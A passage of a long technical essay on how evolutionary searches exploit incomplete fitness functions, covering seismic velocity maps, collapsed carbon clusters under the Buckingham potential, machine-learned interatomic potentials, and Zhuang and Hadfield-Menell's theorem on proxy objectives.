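A small calculation shows how a sandwich can pass. Take a uniform layer 1,500 metres thick in which sound travels at 3,000 m/s, and replace it with 300 metres of rock at 6,000 m/s, 600 metres at 1,500 m/s and another 300 metres at 6,000 m/s. These are the extremes of Singh's range, and rock as slow as water between two slabs of the hardest sediment is clearly absurd. A wave still takes exactly one second to go straight down and up. At other distances, bending the rays at each boundary by Snell's law, as lens designers do, gives these times for the echo from the bottom:

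| Distance from explosion to receiver | Uniform rock | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.0000 s | 1.0000 s |
| 500 m | 1.0138 s | 1.0136 s |
| 1,000 m | 1.0541 s | 1.0512 s |
| 2,000 m | 1.2019 s | 1.1708 s |

The times agree closely at short distances because they depend almost entirely on one average, the root-mean-square speed. If the wave spends a time tᵢ in rock with speed vᵢ, the square of this average is Σvᵢ²tᵢ / Σtᵢ. In the sandwich, the wave spends 0.2 seconds at 6,000 m/s and 0.8 seconds at 1,500 m/s, so the square is 0.2 × 36 million + 0.8 × 2.25 million = 9 million, and the average is 3,000 m/s. Countless other combinations give the same average. But the bottom boundary is 1,200 metres deep in the sandwich and 1,500 metres deep in the uniform layer.

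At the 2,000-metre receiver, the two differ by 31 thousandths of a second, but a search that can also vary the speeds sideways has many more ways to make up such differences. Little else steers the search away from the sandwich. The sharp jumps in speed inside a real sandwich would send back strong echoes of their own, which the recording does not contain. Semblance measures how well the recorded echoes line up, and does not check whether the map would have produced others.

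All the times in the table follow from correct physics, and the argument doesn't depend on a bug in the code. This distinguishes the seismic case from Sims's swimming creatures and Feldt's aircraft brakes. The debugging in the 1999 paper's title refers to fixing the fitness function, which described only part of what geophysicists want from a map.

Even a complete simulation would not remove the need for extra knowledge. If the seismograms are free of noise and the simulation is exact, the correct map has a least-squares error of zero. No other map can beat that, though others may tie with it or come very close. Real recordings contain noise, which the correct map does not reproduce. A map with enough adjustable blocks can fit some of that noise, and may then get a lower error than the correct map.

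Semblance already had a good record, and Schoenauer and Sebag mention its successful use on a one-dimensional profile from the North Sea. The older encodings had very probably been supplying the missing knowledge, much as a lens designer's starting form keeps a lens to a sensible size. A spline with few control numbers can hardly represent a sandwich, but once Schoenauer's group gave the search freely placed blocks, nothing else in the specification ruled one out. Schoenauer and Sebag similarly conclude that some widely accepted objectives may rely on common-sense rules that the evolutionary algorithm does not have.

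### The repair, and two rules that stayed outside it

The group fixed this by alternating between the two fitness functions. The population evolved for five to ten generations under semblance and then for two to five under least squares. Maps with good semblance and absurd geology died out in the least-squares phase, probably because their simulated seismograms contained echoes that the recorded ones lacked. Each explosion requires its own simulation, so to save time the group began with few explosions and added more as the search went on.

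The best maps of part of the Picrocol model, divided into 80 by 70 cells, had an average error of about 12% in the speeds. The error was below 5% in three quarters of the area, so it must have averaged at least 33% in the rest. The 20,000 evaluations of each fitness function took 200 hours on a workstation of the time. The geophysicists on the project found these results very encouraging.

The repair worked without anybody stating what a plausible map looks like. Schoenauer and Sebag thought the search space should shrink further, and they name two things experts know very well, that speeds do not jump by large amounts from one block to the next and that waves cannot travel slowly through deep rock. A geophysicist could say this in a sentence, so the knowledge was not entirely tacit, but the sentence would leave undefined how large a jump is too large, or how slow is too slow at a given depth.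 Schoenauer and Sebag describe such considerations as very difficult to take into account.

### Regularisation

Geophysicists have a standard way of writing down a rule like the one about jumps. Regularisation adds a penalty for unlikely maps to the measure of misfit, and the search then minimises

J(v) = Σ (recorded − simulated from v)² + λ R(v)

The first term is the least-squares error of a map of speeds v. The second, R(v), measures how unlikely the map looks, and the number λ sets how much that counts. A common choice is the roughness

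R(v) = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring cells i and j. In kilometres per second, the sandwich has two internal jumps of 4.5, so its roughness is 2 × 4.5² = 40.5. The roughness of the uniform layer is zero. If the two fit the echoes about equally well, even a small λ is enough to make the uniform layer win.

A penalty on squared differences favours blurred boundaries, which suits rock that changes gradually but is wrong for a sharp contact. At a real boundary where the speed rises from 3 to 4.5 km/s, one sharp jump adds 1.5² = 2.25 to R, but the same rise in five steps of 0.3 adds only 5 × 0.3² = 0.45. If R adds up the absolute differences instead, both versions add 1.5 and the sharp boundary has no disadvantage. Somebody who knows the geology has to choose between these penalties and also choose λ. If λ is too small, the sandwiches come back, and if it is too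 large, the search returns rock of a single speed whatever the echoes were.

### Bayesian priors

Probability theory gives these choices a clearer meaning. In a Bayesian calculation, the geophysicist first assigns every possible map a probability, called the prior, that reflects what is known before the survey. Bayes' rule then combines it with the recording d:

P(v | d) ∝ P(d | v) × P(v)

The probability of a map given the recording is proportional to the probability that the map would produce that recording, multiplied by the map's prior probability.

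Regularisation turns out to be a special case. Suppose that the recording errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and that the prior treats differences between neighbouring cells as normally distributed with variance τ². Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and multiplying by −2σ² gives, apart from a constant,

Σ (recorded − simulated from v)² + (σ²/τ²) R(v)

This is the earlier formula with λ = σ²/τ². The weight is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on the noise in the recordings, which one can estimate, and on how much neighbouring rocks usually differ, for which measurements in existing wells provide some evidence. If τ is 0.5 km/s, each jump in the sandwich is nine standard deviations from the expected value, so the sandwich is almost impossible under the prior.

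A Bayesian calculation can also return a range of maps with their probabilities, which shows the uncertainty better than a single best map when different maps fit the data equally well. But it requires a prior probability for every conceivable map, including kinds of map nobody has thought of. Geologists can check a proposed prior without doing any mathematics by looking at maps drawn from it at random. If these look like no rock they have ever seen, the prior is wrong, even if they cannot say which number to change.

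*Solving geologic problems with interactive inversion*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore, describes another approach, in which a genetic algorithm shows its candidate solutions to a user and uses the user's ranking in place of the numerical misfit. The method uses rankings because, according to the article, people find it hard to express a subjective judgement as an absolute value and much easier to compare examples.

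### Priors from geological examples and geological history

A prior can also come from examples. Geostatistical methods use wells and other data to estimate how closely neighbouring rocks resemble each other, then generate maps with the same degree of resemblance. *Leveraging Geostatistical Seismic Inversion* (Nascimento, Maul and Lupinacci, 2025) combines this type of inversion with a genetic algorithm to characterise oil reservoirs, so evolutionary search is still in use in this field. Other researchers train a generative model, a neural network like those that produce images, on a large collection of geological maps. The network converts a list of random numbers into a map that resembles the examples. A search that varies only those numbers will rarely produce a pile of unrelated blocks, and no geologist has to define what makes a map look natural. The expert knowledge is now in the choice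 of examples. A network trained only on gently folded layers is very unlikely to produce a salt dome, and testing it on more maps of gently folded layers would not reveal the problem.

Singh tried to build geological knowledge into the encoding. His thesis dealt with foothills, where colliding plates have folded the rock and pushed sheets of it over one another. Each candidate specified a stack of flat layers, a set of faults, and the distance the rock had slid along each fault. The program simulated these movements to produce a map. The rules of movement preserved the length and thickness of the layers, which slipped over each other like the pages of a bent paperback. No sequence of these movements could produce a random heap of blocks.

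The encoding worked on artificial problems in which the data were the slopes of layers and the positions of faults, as a geologist might measure them at the surface or in a well. It had only limited success when Singh tried to fit these data and the seismic data together. He went back to an ordinary grid of speeds, smoothed the speeds along the layers to make the maps more realistic, and used two measures of flatness together. This gave satisfactory results on Marmousi, a realistic artificial test case.

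Singh had a good reason for avoiding simple rules. He writes that one could tell the search that speed should increase with depth, but the interesting regions are precisely those where this rule fails. In foothills, for example, a sheet of old, fast rock may lie on top of younger, slower rock. A strict ban on slow rock under fast rock would remove the sandwiches, but also the structure that the company had hoped to find.

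A prior is less strict than a ban, but it can also keep a real structure off the map. Suppose only one site in a thousand has a buried slow layer, and the echoes at one site are 20 times as likely with the layer as without it. The odds are then 20 to 999, so the layer has a probability of about 2% and the most probable map leaves it out. That is correct if the site is typical, but exploration companies do not choose sites at random. If one in ten of the sites they survey has such a layer, the odds become 20 to 9, and the same echoes give a probability of about 69%.

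The later published version of Singh's method nevertheless uses the rule about depth. *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms* (Singh, Duquet and colleagues, 2008) includes the knowledge that speed increases with depth and varies slowly along layers. They report that adding this knowledge made the problem better behaved and helped the search converge faster. The complete method was at least a hundred times faster than other random searches. In his thesis, Singh had also tested his grid method on real data from the North Sea, where a salt dome interrupts the layers. The method imaged the surroundings well but could not resolve the dome.

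## Carbon structures with all the atoms at one point

The layers of fast and slow rock obeyed the physics of sound waves and were unrealistic only as geology. In the third case from the Lehman collection, the search returned a physically impossible arrangement of atoms that scored excellently on a formula supplied by physicists.

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Such arrangements have a good chance of being stable because atoms tend to settle into them. The physicists hoped for something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms joined in the pattern of a football. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the evolutionary algorithm used the energy from that model as its fitness function, selecting for lower values. The search found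 very low-energy structures in which every carbon atom sat at the same point in space.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists changed the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The next run again produced excellent energies, this time by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

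The collection cites no publication for the story. Punch's account comes from only one side of the quarrel and leaves out the date, the energy model and the second law. General knowledge of energy models suggests a likely reason the atoms ended up at one point, but nobody can confirm it for this case.

### What happens below the fitted distances

Accurate quantum-mechanical energies take a long time to compute. Ali, Smith and Hobday (2006), in *The Structure of Atomic and Molecular Clusters, Optimised using Classical Potentials*, mention that calculating the forces between a few tens of atoms can take days. Physicists therefore often use simpler formulas and adjust the constants until the results match measurements or a set of accurate calculations. These data mostly describe atoms at normal distances from each other. *An Empirical Tight-Binding Model for Titanium Phase Transformations* states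 that its fitting data contain no distance below a certain minimum, so the model's form is guaranteed to be correct only above that minimum. Below it, a formula may still return a number, with no warning that it is meaningless.

The Buckingham potential, a common formula for the energy of two atoms at distance r, shows how wrong that number can be:

U(r) = A e^(−r/ρ) − C/r⁶

The first term is the repulsion between atoms whose electron clouds overlap. The second is the weak attraction that acts between all atoms. A, ρ and C are fitted constants. A widely used model of silica glass has A = 1,389 eV, ρ = 0.362 Å and C = 175 eV·Å⁶ for two oxygen atoms. (An electronvolt, eV, is a unit of energy, and an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) These values give:

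| Distance (Å) | Repulsion (eV) | Attraction (eV) | Total (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 3.0 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2.0 | 5.6 | −2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 22.1 | −15.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 | 87.9 | −175 | −87.1 |
| 0.5 | 349 | −11,200 | −10,851 |
| 0.1 | 1,054 | −175,000,000 | about −175,000,000 |

Down to 1.5 Å, the energy rises as the atoms approach each other, as it should. At shorter distances the attraction is stronger, because the repulsion can never exceed A, which is 1,389 eV, while the attraction grows without limit. The silica model also includes the electrical repulsion between the two atoms, but at 0.1 Å this adds only about 200 eV. Tsili, Dyer and colleagues (2023), in *First Order Methods for Geometric Optimization of Crystal Structures*, call the approach to zero distance the "Buckingham catastrophe".

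A formula like this gives the best possible score to a structure with all its atoms at one point. Sixty atoms form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. A buckyball has only 90 bonds, but when all sixty atoms are at one point, all 1,770 pairs contribute an enormous negative energy.

A model with this defect can still pass years of testing, because most simulations start from a realistic structure and move the atoms in small steps. To reach the false region, two atoms would have to cross the 6.7 eV barrier at 1.5 Å, and the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.025 eV. A search that starts from random positions can place atoms inside the barrier. If a program scatters 60 atoms in a cube with sides of 10 Å, an average of about 21 pairs will be closer than 1.5 Å. For those pairs, the energy falls as the distance shrinks towards zero.

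### Genetic searches that found the cage

Other groups ran genetic searches on carbon in the 1990s and got sensible structures. *Molecular geometry optimization with a genetic algorithm* (Deaven and Ho, 1995) describes the best-known of these searches. The program cut each of two parent clusters along a random plane and joined the upper part of one to the lower part of the other. It then moved the child's atoms to the nearest energy minimum, and kept the child if it had lower energy than an existing member of the population. Starting from random coordinates with a population of four, it found the buckyball after about 5,000 matings. Earlier attempts with simulated annealing, a method that imitates slow cooling, had all failed to find it.

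Like the Buckingham formula, the energy model that Deaven and Ho used gives ever lower energies as atoms get very close together. The physicist Nikita Medvedev encountered this problem when he simulated diamond under intense X-ray pulses. His paper *Modeling warm dense matter formation within tight binding approximation* (2019) reports that the model's energy "negatively diverges at short distances". Atoms with more than a few electronvolts of energy risk getting this close, which makes the simulated material implode.

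Deaven and Ho had a rule against such close approaches, but it was part of their search procedure. One of their mutations moved atoms by random amounts, repeating this between 5 and 50 times, and after each step the program separated any atoms that were "unphysically close". This kept that mutation from producing collapsed clusters for scoring, but it did not correct the energy formula. Anyone who uses the formula in a new search therefore gets the error without the rule. Punch's physicists may have supplied a model that had always run inside software with such safeguards, but there is no evidence either way.

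The rule cannot explain the buckyball, however. Deaven and Ho switched mutation off for the run they describe, and they do not mention what kept the atoms apart. Selection can't have done so, because it would have made a collapse worse. The program chose parents with probability proportional to e^(−E/0.2), where E is the energy per atom in electronvolts. It would have favoured a collapsed cluster 10 eV per atom below the rest by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and that cluster would have taken over the population at once. Since the cage appeared reliably over a wide range of settings, the search evidently avoided collapse. A search can therefore produce a realistic structure even when the energy model gives collapsed clusters a falsely low energy.

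The mutations did help with smaller clusters. For 20 atoms, nearly all runs without mutation got stuck in simple rings, but when the program mutated 5% of the children, about a quarter of the runs found the structure with the lowest energy.

Hobday and Smith, in *Optimisation of carbon cluster geometry using a genetic algorithm*, also searched successfully for clusters of 3 to 60 carbon atoms. Their later work with Ali used a formula by Donald Brenner in which repulsion and attraction are both exponentials, but repulsion grows faster as the atoms approach. A pile of atoms therefore scores badly, and the search needs no separate rule against it. With this formula, Ali and colleagues found closed or nearly closed cages for every cluster from 18 to 60 atoms.

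Their silicon results show a milder problem with fitted formulas. The best 18-atom cluster split into two separate pieces, which can't be rejected on sight the way a structure with all its atoms at one point can. Ali and colleagues point out that the silicon formula was fitted to bulk material and is less accurate for small clusters. Another group had used a more accurate method and found a single intact cluster, but had not calculated whether two pieces would have lower energy.

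### Minimum distances and added repulsion

A minimum-distance rule is the most direct way to keep a search out of the false region. The program checks the distances between atoms before it calculates any energy, and discards or repairs a candidate whose atoms are too close. Structure-search programs commonly let users set such limits for each pair of elements, but somebody still has to choose the values. The shortest ordinary bond between two carbon atoms, in acetylene, is about 1.2 Å, so a limit of 1.0 Å is safe for carbon, but 1.3 Å would exclude real molecules.

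A carelessly written rule against overlapping atoms may achieve nothing. In their statement of the optimisation problem, Tsili and colleagues require every distance between atoms to be greater than zero. This excludes atoms at exactly the same point but still allows them to be 0.1 Å apart, where the silica formula gives an energy of −175 million eV. In practice, they relied on adapting the optimisation steps to avoid the catastrophe, and found a trade-off between robustness and speed.

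Physicists can also repair the formula. Medvedev added an "exponential wall", an extra repulsion of 100 e^(1/r) eV between atoms less than about 1.2 Å apart. It comes to 739 eV at 0.5 Å and 2.2 million eV at 0.1 Å. With the wall, his simulated diamond remained numerically stable at extremely high temperatures. He describes the wall as a numerical trick and warns against expecting correct high-pressure physics from it, but it may be enough for a search that only has to avoid such short distances.

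A more principled repair weakens the attraction at short range. *Beyond Born-Mayer* (2016) describes the method of Tang and Toennies, which multiplies the attractive term by a damping factor. For the 1/r⁶ term, the factor is

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x⁶/6!)

where x is the distance multiplied by a constant. If that constant is 1/ρ, the attraction between the two oxygen atoms at 0.1 Å falls from 175 million eV to about 3 eV, and the repulsion of 1,054 eV easily wins. But the factor also removes more than a quarter of the attraction at 3 Å, so the constants need fitting again.

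The silica model shows how a repair can leave a second fault. A later version adds a repulsion of 113/r²⁴ eV between oxygen atoms. This is negligible at 2 Å but almost 2 billion eV at 0.5 Å, so the bottomless hole disappears. At about 1.08 Å, though, the new term is only 18 eV, and its sum with the other two non-electrical terms is −22 eV, roughly a thousand times deeper than their ordinary minimum near 4 Å. The electrical repulsion cancels most of this, but the total is still lower than at 2.6 Å, a typical distance between neighbouring oxygen atoms in silica. The energy barrier keeps ordinary simulations of glass out of this dip, but a search that places atoms at random could land in it. Punch's patched model may have failed in a similar way, or in a completely different one.

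### False low-energy states in machine-learned models

Many researchers now use machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models trained on large numbers of quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of any arrangement of atoms. These models are much faster than the calculations, but they too can be wrong about arrangements unlike those in their training data.

Some machine-learned potentials still allow atoms to sit far too close together. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) reports structures in which a few lead atoms were only 1.3 to 1.7 Å apart, less than half the normal distance of about 3.5 Å. The paper attributes them to a "hole" in the learned energies. It was only a local minimum, so realistic structures still had lower energies, and it never appeared in simulations that sampled the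 possible structures more broadly. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) cites several crystal-discovery studies in which an optimisation with a learned model finished normally on an unphysical structure, while the slower quantum-mechanical optimisation failed to converge, which at least showed that something was wrong.

*Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest modern parallel to Punch's search. The team ran evolutionary searches for the most stable crystal structures of 12 compounds, using 12 learned models in turn as the fitness function. Each run evolved 100 structures for 100 generations. With most of the models, the searches found the correct structure for most compounds. The main exception was M3GNet, from 2022, which scored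 a wrong structure as more stable than the correct one for ten of the eleven compounds with tabulated results.

All 12 models failed on silver perchlorate, AgClO₄. In the real crystal, each chlorine atom is bonded to four oxygen atoms, but the searches returned structures containing separate O₂ molecules. Eleven models gave their best false structure an energy 0.157 to 0.221 eV per atom lower than that of the real one, and the twelfth gave an energy about 10 eV per atom lower. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the training data contained too little molecular oxygen. A minimum-distance rule would be a poor remedy, because the atoms in a real O₂ molecule are about 1.2 Å apart. A limit strict enough to exclude the false structures would also exclude every real crystal that contains O₂.

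Marcial and colleagues expect retraining on examples with molecular oxygen to fix this fault easily. That is plausible for one identified gap, but more data does not always help. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found unphysical minima in every learned potential it tested on molecules, and models trained on additional data from across the energy landscape had more of them. An older semi-empirical method produced none when explored in the same way.

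Other false states look reasonable. In *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Liu, Wang and Shen (2026) relaxed ten structures that learned models had predicted to be separate stable states, using density-functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical approximation. Nine relaxed into an already known structure, and the tenth matched the known structure in symmetry and almost exactly in energy.

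Comparing several models would not have exposed these errors. In the same study, three models predicted whether structures were stable against particular small distortions. When the models split two to one, the reference calculation confirmed the majority's prediction in 55 of 57 cases where the majority predicted stability, but in only 5 of 56 where it predicted instability. Even when all three predicted instability, the reference calculation confirmed it in only 5 of 14 cases. Liu and colleagues recommend checking such predictions by calculating the reference forces after moving the atoms slightly in opposite directions, which takes little computation. This check rejected 9 of 12 predicted instabilities in a new set of structures.

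Checking candidates against a more accurate method is a sound general remedy because nobody has to guess the fault beforehand. But any faults in the more accurate method carry over. For Na₂CN₂, the version of density-functional theory that Marcial and colleagues used as their main reference ranked an unusually loose packing slightly ahead of the alternatives, and none of the other versions they tried did.

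### Missing constraint or faulty simulator

Lehman and colleagues blame the fitness function, but they describe the second failure as "another edge case in the simulator". One test of which was at fault is whether a perfect simulator would have prevented the failure. By this test, the simulator was at fault in the carbon case. Two carbon nuclei 0.1 Å apart repel each other with an energy of several thousand electronvolts, so a simulator with accurate physics would have given a pile of atoms a terrible score. A perfect simulator would not have ruled out the lens 20 metres thick, because the simulator was right about how well that lens focused light.

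The physicists could answer that their model was never meant for atoms so close together. Every fitted formula has a limited range, and using one outside its range is the user's mistake. On this view, the search was missing a constraint on the minimum distance between atoms, below which the scores are meaningless. Such a limit can be specified, since the titanium model's minimum distance comes directly from its fitting data.

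Both descriptions fit, because the specification lacked two pieces of knowledge. The first, that atoms cannot occupy the same point, hardly counts as expert knowledge, since Punch's team surely knew it as well as the physicists did. The second was the range over which the energy formula was valid, which the people who had fitted the formula were best placed to know. Lehman and colleagues' point about implicit knowledge applies much better to the second than to the first.

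Responsibility is divided in a similar way. The physicists knew the model, or could have looked up how it was fitted. Punch's team knew that an evolutionary search tries arrangements no physicist would set up by hand. Neither side needed to learn the other's field to prevent the first failure. Calculating the energy of two atoms at a few distances between 3 Å and 0.1 Å takes seconds, and would have revealed any hole like the one in the Buckingham formula before the first run. It would not have caught the silver perchlorate structures, in which the oxygen atoms are at a normal distance for O₂.

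## Why search violates the constraints nobody wrote down

The rules of the quartet contest did not require thick glass, and semblance did not reward absurd geology. But a search often pushes anything its specification omits to an extreme rather than leaving it at an ordinary value. A small invented example shows why.

### A negligible gain and 20 metres of glass

Suppose that a lens has only two adjustable numbers, a curvature c and a thickness t in millimetres, and that its image error is

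E = (c − 1)² + 1/(1 + t)

The search tries to make E as small as possible. The best curvature is 1, but there is no best thickness, because a thicker lens always has a slightly smaller error. With c = 1, the formula gives:

| Thickness | Error E | Reduction from one more millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 300 mm | 0.0033 | 0.00001 |
| 2,000 mm | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 |
| 20,000 mm | 0.00005 | 0.0000000025 |

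Suppose also that nobody looking at the image can see an error below 0.05. A designer would stop at 30 mm or earlier, since another 19,970 mm of glass would bring no visible improvement. But an algorithm that keeps whichever of two candidates has the lower score would select 20 metres over 30 mm, and 21 metres over 20. It would even select a less accurate curvature, because a 20-metre lens with a curvature of 1.17 scores 0.029, which still beats the perfect curve at 30 mm.

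The formula includes the effect of thickness on the image but leaves out the added weight, expense and space. Leaving out a penalty for thickness amounts to setting it at zero. If the designer adds 0.001 to the error for every millimetre of thickness, the best thickness is about 31 mm. At a millionth per millimetre, it is about a metre. At zero, there is no best thickness, and the lens can keep getting thicker for as long as the search runs.

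Ordinary design software could use the same formula for years without trouble. A simple downhill method takes steps in proportion to the slope, and this formula's slope flattens quickly. Starting from 30 mm, the method would take about 40 million times as long to reach 20 metres as to reach 60 mm, so somebody would stop it long before then. An evolution strategy can enlarge its random changes while they keep succeeding, so a nearly flat slope slows it much less.

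### Few candidates are plausible in every respect

Real designs have many more than two numbers. Suppose that a candidate consists of 20 numbers, that each is plausible over half the range the encoding allows, and that one implausible number makes the whole candidate implausible. If each number's plausibility is independent of the others, the fraction of candidates that are plausible is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. For 30 numbers, as in Gagné's encoding of the imaging lens, it would be about one in a billion.

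The fraction of plausible candidates depends heavily on how wide the plausible ranges are. If each of the 20 numbers is plausible over 90% of its range, 12% of candidates are plausible on all 20. Real conditions also interact, so the true fraction could be well above or below these figures.

Plausible designs usually score better than random ones, so their rarity alone doesn't make the winner implausible. But implausible designs may be so numerous that they still make up most of the high scorers. Suppose that one design in a million is plausible, and that half of the plausible designs score very well but only one in 10,000 of the implausible ones does. High scorers that no expert would accept then outnumber the acceptable ones by about 200 to one.

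A designer who refines a known lens rarely encounters implausible designs, because the lens is plausible to begin with and usually remains so as it is refined. When a global search starts from random candidates, almost all of them are implausible, and improving their scores may not make them plausible.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain assumptions a search drives every attribute its objective omits to the lowest possible value. They describe the world by L attributes, each something a person wants more of. For a lens, these might be sharpness, lightness, compactness and ease of manufacture. The overall value of a state s to the person is its utility U(s), which rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C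 also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The objective, which they call a proxy, includes fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it includes.

Their first theorem states that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose the search has settled on a lens that could still be heavier. Making it slightly heavier leaves the score unchanged, because the objective does not include weight, but it lowers the cost C and frees some resources. Using those resources to make the lens a little sharper gives a feasible lens with a better score, so the search had not finished.

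The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the same tendency informally. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of the others. One possible course of the search is:

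| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. Utility reaches its highest possible value midway and then falls below where it began.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. It requires that, for any utility level u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or has utility below u. If some omitted attribute can also fall low enough, the search eventually takes utility below u. The proof starts from the state with the highest score in the set. Lowering the omitted attribute frees resources to raise an included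 one, which lets the search reach a higher score. The new state still satisfies the cost limit but scores higher than every state in the set, so its utility must be below u.

The result depends heavily on the condition that an attribute can fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two attributes x and y, neither of which can be negative, a utility of x + y, and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A search that maximises x alone ends with y at zero and x at about 4.25. This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly for someone who started with 2 of each, even though the search drove y to its minimum. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility with a lowest possible value, and surely an incomplete objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

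Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The first theorem then implies that a search which settles on a final state will leave things worse than they were. This condition is easier to apply to engineering, because a client doesn't have to assign a number to every lens. The client only needs to know that any lens of the greatest permitted thickness would be worse than the one already in use. Neither version of the condition establishes how long the decline takes, and Neth notes that the search may improve things for a while first.

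### How well the theorem fits the three cases

The lens 20 metres thick fits the proof best, because its specification let compactness fall without limit. But the proof also assumes that every sacrifice of an omitted attribute allows some gain in an included one, which is doubtful here. A 59 cm lens scored about as well as the 23-metre one, so most of the extra glass may have added almost nothing to the score. Any gain is enough for the proof, as in the invented example, but the published figures don't establish that every extra metre produced one.

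The evolved imaging lens also fits this pattern fairly well, since the search made the image sharper in theory by reducing tolerance to manufacturing errors, an attribute the fitness function omitted.

The theorem fits the underground maps less well, because making a map less geologically plausible does not in itself flatten the lines. Layers of fast and slow rock line up the echoes about as well as uniform rock does, so a search may gain nothing by choosing them. Some absurd maps did score better than the correct one, but semblance did not rise steadily as plausibility fell. The counting argument explains these maps better. Most arrangements of freely placed blocks that fit the echoes are probably implausible, and their semblance scores don't distinguish them from the rest. This also agrees with Singh's report that the maps were meaningless only at times, whereas under the theorem's assumptions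 every search that ran to completion would have failed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not cover the carbon-atom example. They assume that the objective correctly measures the attributes it includes and fails only by leaving others out. Punch's search was supposed to minimise energy, but the formula calculated energy incorrectly.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that comes closer. Cross and colleagues take a scoring function that matches human values and add a very thin spike at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. The altered function is accurate almost everywhere, yet a strong enough search ends on the spike. They call their construction "not particularly natural" and stress that they have proved only that such functions exist, not that they are likely. But the Buckingham potential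 has much the same shape, so such spikes can evidently arise without anyone constructing them.

### Why nobody can complete the list

The obvious remedy, writing down everything that matters, is hard to carry out. The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic, and he named it the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription* is the rule that a rowboat can carry people across a river. The rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken, and fit each other. Adding further conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another.

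McCarthy then turns to a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. If the puzzle excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the solver is shown the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. Each exclusion takes one sentence to write but doesn't prevent the next suggestion.

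People avoid this by assuming a normal case. McCarthy's method, circumscription, formalizes this habit by assuming that the only bridges, leaks and monsters are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. A person who then learns of a bridge withdraws the assumption. A fitness function contains no such assumption, so the search may return any candidate that the encoding can produce. Adding circumscription would not be enough, because somebody would still have to write the relevant common sense into the program.

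An engineer might reply that a lens has far less to specify than a riverbank. Fifteen numbers describe one of Gagné's quartet lenses, and a designer could set limits for all of them in an afternoon. McCarthy mentions a similar way to exclude unintended solutions to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The standard encoding records only how many missionaries, cannibals and boats are on the starting bank. This allows 32 combinations, so the encoding cannot represent a solution that uses a helicopter.

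Limiting each number separately does not rule out bad combinations, however. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any of these may be absurd even if each number is acceptable by itself. Every speed in the rock layers was within the normal range, but a geophysicist would object to their order.

Even a complete list of attributes would not settle how much each one counts. Cross and colleagues describe a program that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, cheaper ingredients allow more meals. Even if the objective rises with both quantities, its maximum can be where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and no customer is satisfied.

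### Terms that courts and custom supply

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that nobody can write out in full. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, mention a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

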